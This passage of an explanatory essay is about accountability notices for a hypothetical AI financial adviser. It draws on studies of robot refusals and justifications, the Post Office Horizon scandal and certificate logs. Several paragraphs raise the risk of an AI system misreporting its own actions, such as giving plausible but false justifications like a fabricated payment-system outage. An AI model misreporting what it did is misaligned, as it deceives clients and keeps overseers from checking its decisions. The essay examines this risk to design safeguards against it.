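In *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues argue that a useful explanation answers at least one of three questions: what were the main factors in the decision, would changing one of them have changed the result, and why did two similar cases end differently? The notice answers the first two. Answering the third requires other clients' records, so Ana would need an auditor or a public body to do it.

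The firm has to send a notice to every client, including those outside the cautious group. If Ana had ticked the second box by mistake, her notice should read, "You are not in our cautious group, so this limit did not apply. Your score is 0.8." This notice is the most likely to prevent harm, and a firm that reported only the checks it ran would not send it.

Ordinary software should fill in the notice from the stored record, since a chatbot's own report of what it did is unreliable. If the firm sends the notice a few days before it buys, a correction costs less to make and is easier to believe, because after a loss any client has a reason to say they ticked the wrong box.

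A notice for C2 would have to go to the contact details already on the account, because the person in the chat may be the thief. After Ben's transfer, the firm could text Ana: "At 10:02 we accepted your passport as proof of identity. If you did not show it to us, call this number." The monitor, the 3,000 forged documents and the signed attestation did not reveal the bug, but Ana knows she didn't show anyone her passport that morning. If the firm holds the transfer long enough for her to answer, she can stop it.

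### Reasons for refusing a request

Affected people also need an explanation when a system refuses to act. If Ana asks for a transfer before the adviser has confirmed her identity, and the payment system is also down, the adviser has two true reasons to refuse and could give either or both.

Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, in *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, tested a similar choice with 97 Americans. They watched videos in which a man or woman told a small robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person called Gabbie. The cup was empty or held water or hot coffee. Each participant saw three such requests, and for each one chose among four refusals:

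| The robot's refusal | Times chosen, out of 291 |
|---|---|
| It would be wrong | 132 |
| It would be wrong, and the robot would probably fail | 126 |
| No reason | 20 |
| The robot would probably fail | 13 |

The choices hardly varied with how harmful or difficult the request was. Some participants thought mentioning the robot's limits weakened the moral point, while others wanted to know what the robot could do. Hanson and colleagues had told every participant how hard each action was for the robot, so the experiment may understate how useful that information would be to someone who didn't have it.

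This suggests the adviser should mention the identity rule every time. If it mentions only the payment system, Ana may wait for a repair and then be refused again. But the experiment measured which refusal people liked, and nobody tested which one helped them decide what to do next.

A system may also have to break one norm to keep another. Suppose the adviser breaks the norm of paying on time by holding back an urgent house payment because Ana's identity check has failed. It could explain the delay by saying "the identity check failed". A justification would also include the value behind the decision: "I held the payment because someone else might have been trying to take your money."

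*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people in total. Justifications did more than mere explanations to reduce disapproval of a robot that had broken a norm and restore trust in it, even among people who thought it had made the wrong choice. The paper concludes that people can blame a robot for one action and still respect its general ability to make decisions.

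That respect could be reasonable if the justification describes how the robot really makes decisions. But a language model can justify paying Ana's bill or holding it back equally well, and the client would see only the justification that fits what happened.

People do reject some bad justifications. In an experiment that Vonasch, at the University of Canterbury, worked on, a person or a robot offered someone a cookie and $2, and explained the offer by claiming to have already eaten cookies with friends. People found this implausible from a robot, trusted the robot less and accepted its offer less often. But a false claim that the payment system is down would be plausible, so a client would need a record to expose it.

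### When only the operator has evidence

If the adviser keeps C1, the firm can show it with a proof, a log or a signed statement, but Ana may have no evidence if the adviser breaks it. Hicks (2022) describes this asymmetry in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*. Tools that check compliance help an honest operator demonstrate good behaviour, but they don't necessarily give the person harmed access to evidence of a breach.

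The British Post Office scandal shows how people can be harmed when they can't check the records used against them. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches, were responsible for any losses in their accounts, which were kept in a central computer system called Horizon. Bugs in Horizon could produce false losses, and the Post Office demanded that subpostmasters repay the missing money or face prosecution. Courts presumed that computer evidence was reliable without evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office did not disclose its log of known errors. A single defendant with little money couldn't show that the system was at fault. Subpostmasters succeeded only after they combined their cases, which let them share costs and force the Post Office to disclose more.

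The same thing could happen with C2. Suppose that in one year, 20 clients lose money because the firm credited someone else's identity check to their accounts, and another 20 falsely deny transfers they had made. In all 40 cases, the log entry is "identity: confirmed". Anyone who relies on the log alone will either reject all 40 complaints or accept all 40. To tell the true complaints from the false ones, an investigator needs the passport scans, records of any known bugs and the other complaints, all of which the firm holds.

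A cryptographic proof wouldn't remove the asymmetry, because it can't show that an input was wrong. Hicks gives another reason, using Horizon as an example. If the accounts were right but the screen displayed them incorrectly, a subpostmaster might correct the apparent error by hand and create a real one. A proof about the accounting code would not show that the display was the cause.

The notice reduces the asymmetry because Ana receives a copy of the record before any dispute starts. If the firm signs the notice, she can later prove what the firm told her. The firm might still not send one, so whoever decides disputes should count a missing notice against the firm.

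Hicks also distinguishes between contesting whether a system followed its rule and contesting the rule itself. Ana might accept that her score was below 0.7 but argue that 0.7 is too high for someone who will need the money next year. To make that argument, she needs a notice that includes the limit, her score and the facts the firm ignored, rather than one that only reads "passed".

### Someone who can act on the record

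Most clients will rely on someone else to check records for them, as web users already rely on their browsers. A website proves its identity with a certificate from an outside company, and public logs record these certificates. Most people have never heard of the logs, but their browser can report a certificate missing from the logs.

Anyone can read these logs, but Hicks points out that in practice only browser makers can punish a company that issues bad certificates, by having their browsers reject its certificates. Browsers did this to DigiNotar after hackers broke in, and the company soon went bankrupt. The rejection protected future users but did not compensate people the false certificates had already harmed.

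A consumer group that checks the adviser's records would have less power than a browser maker. It could publish a warning, but it couldn't stop the firm from trading or get Ana's money back. A regulator could perhaps do both, and an ombudsman could decide individual disputes. The consumer group could still help them by noticing that 50 clients had reported the same wrong answer. Each client, seeing only their own records, might think they had ticked the wrong box, just as each subpostmaster had only their own branch's accounts to go on.

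### Privacy, overload and persuasion

Records detailed enough to settle a dispute can expose the people in them. If the message about Ben's passport had included his name and passport number, it would have helped Ana recognise the fraud. But if the firm had misfiled an honest client's check, the same message would have disclosed that client's details to a stranger. It is safer to ask Ana whether she showed her own passport and have an investigator examine the scan. Similarly, if a couple has a joint account, one partner's notice may reveal the other's answers.

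Hicks compares two ways to oversee secret official requests for people's data. One publishes cryptographic proofs that officials followed the correct procedure, and reveals little else. The other, which Hicks helped to design, keeps a log where people can see the requests for their own data, and publishes artificial data from which anyone can recompute the statistics. The first protects confidentiality better, but the second gives people more information to use when officials have not followed the procedure. The firm could similarly give each client their own record and publish only totals, such as the number of corrections and successful complaints.

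If the adviser adjusted Ana's portfolio every trading day, she would also get about 250 notices a year and would probably stop reading them. LeanSide's students skipped green marks even in a session devoted to checking their work. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that explanations also take time to produce, which is why experienced doctors usually don't have to explain their decisions, though newly qualified doctors must explain theirs to senior colleagues. The firm could record every decision but send a notice only for the first purchase and whenever Ana's group, the rule or the kind of portfolio changes. She could still ask for any other record.

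An explanation can make people more confident without helping them judge the system, and this harm is the hardest to detect. Israelsen describes an experiment in which a robot scouted a town for danger and advised a human partner when to wear protective gear. Explanations raised trust when the robot was unreliable and made no significant difference when it was reliable. Some explanations stated the robot's error rate, which could help a partner decide when to ignore its advice, but higher trust alone doesn't show that anyone used them that way. Smith and colleagues cite a study in which tools for interpreting models gave even data scientists a false sense of security.

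The firm could test its notice for this problem in a study before using it. Volunteers would fill in the questionnaire and then receive notices, half of which would have one answer changed. The researchers would count how many people in each group asked for a correction. If 60% of the people with a changed answer asked for one, compared with 5% of the others, the notice would be helping people find mistakes. If both figures were 5%, it would not be helping.
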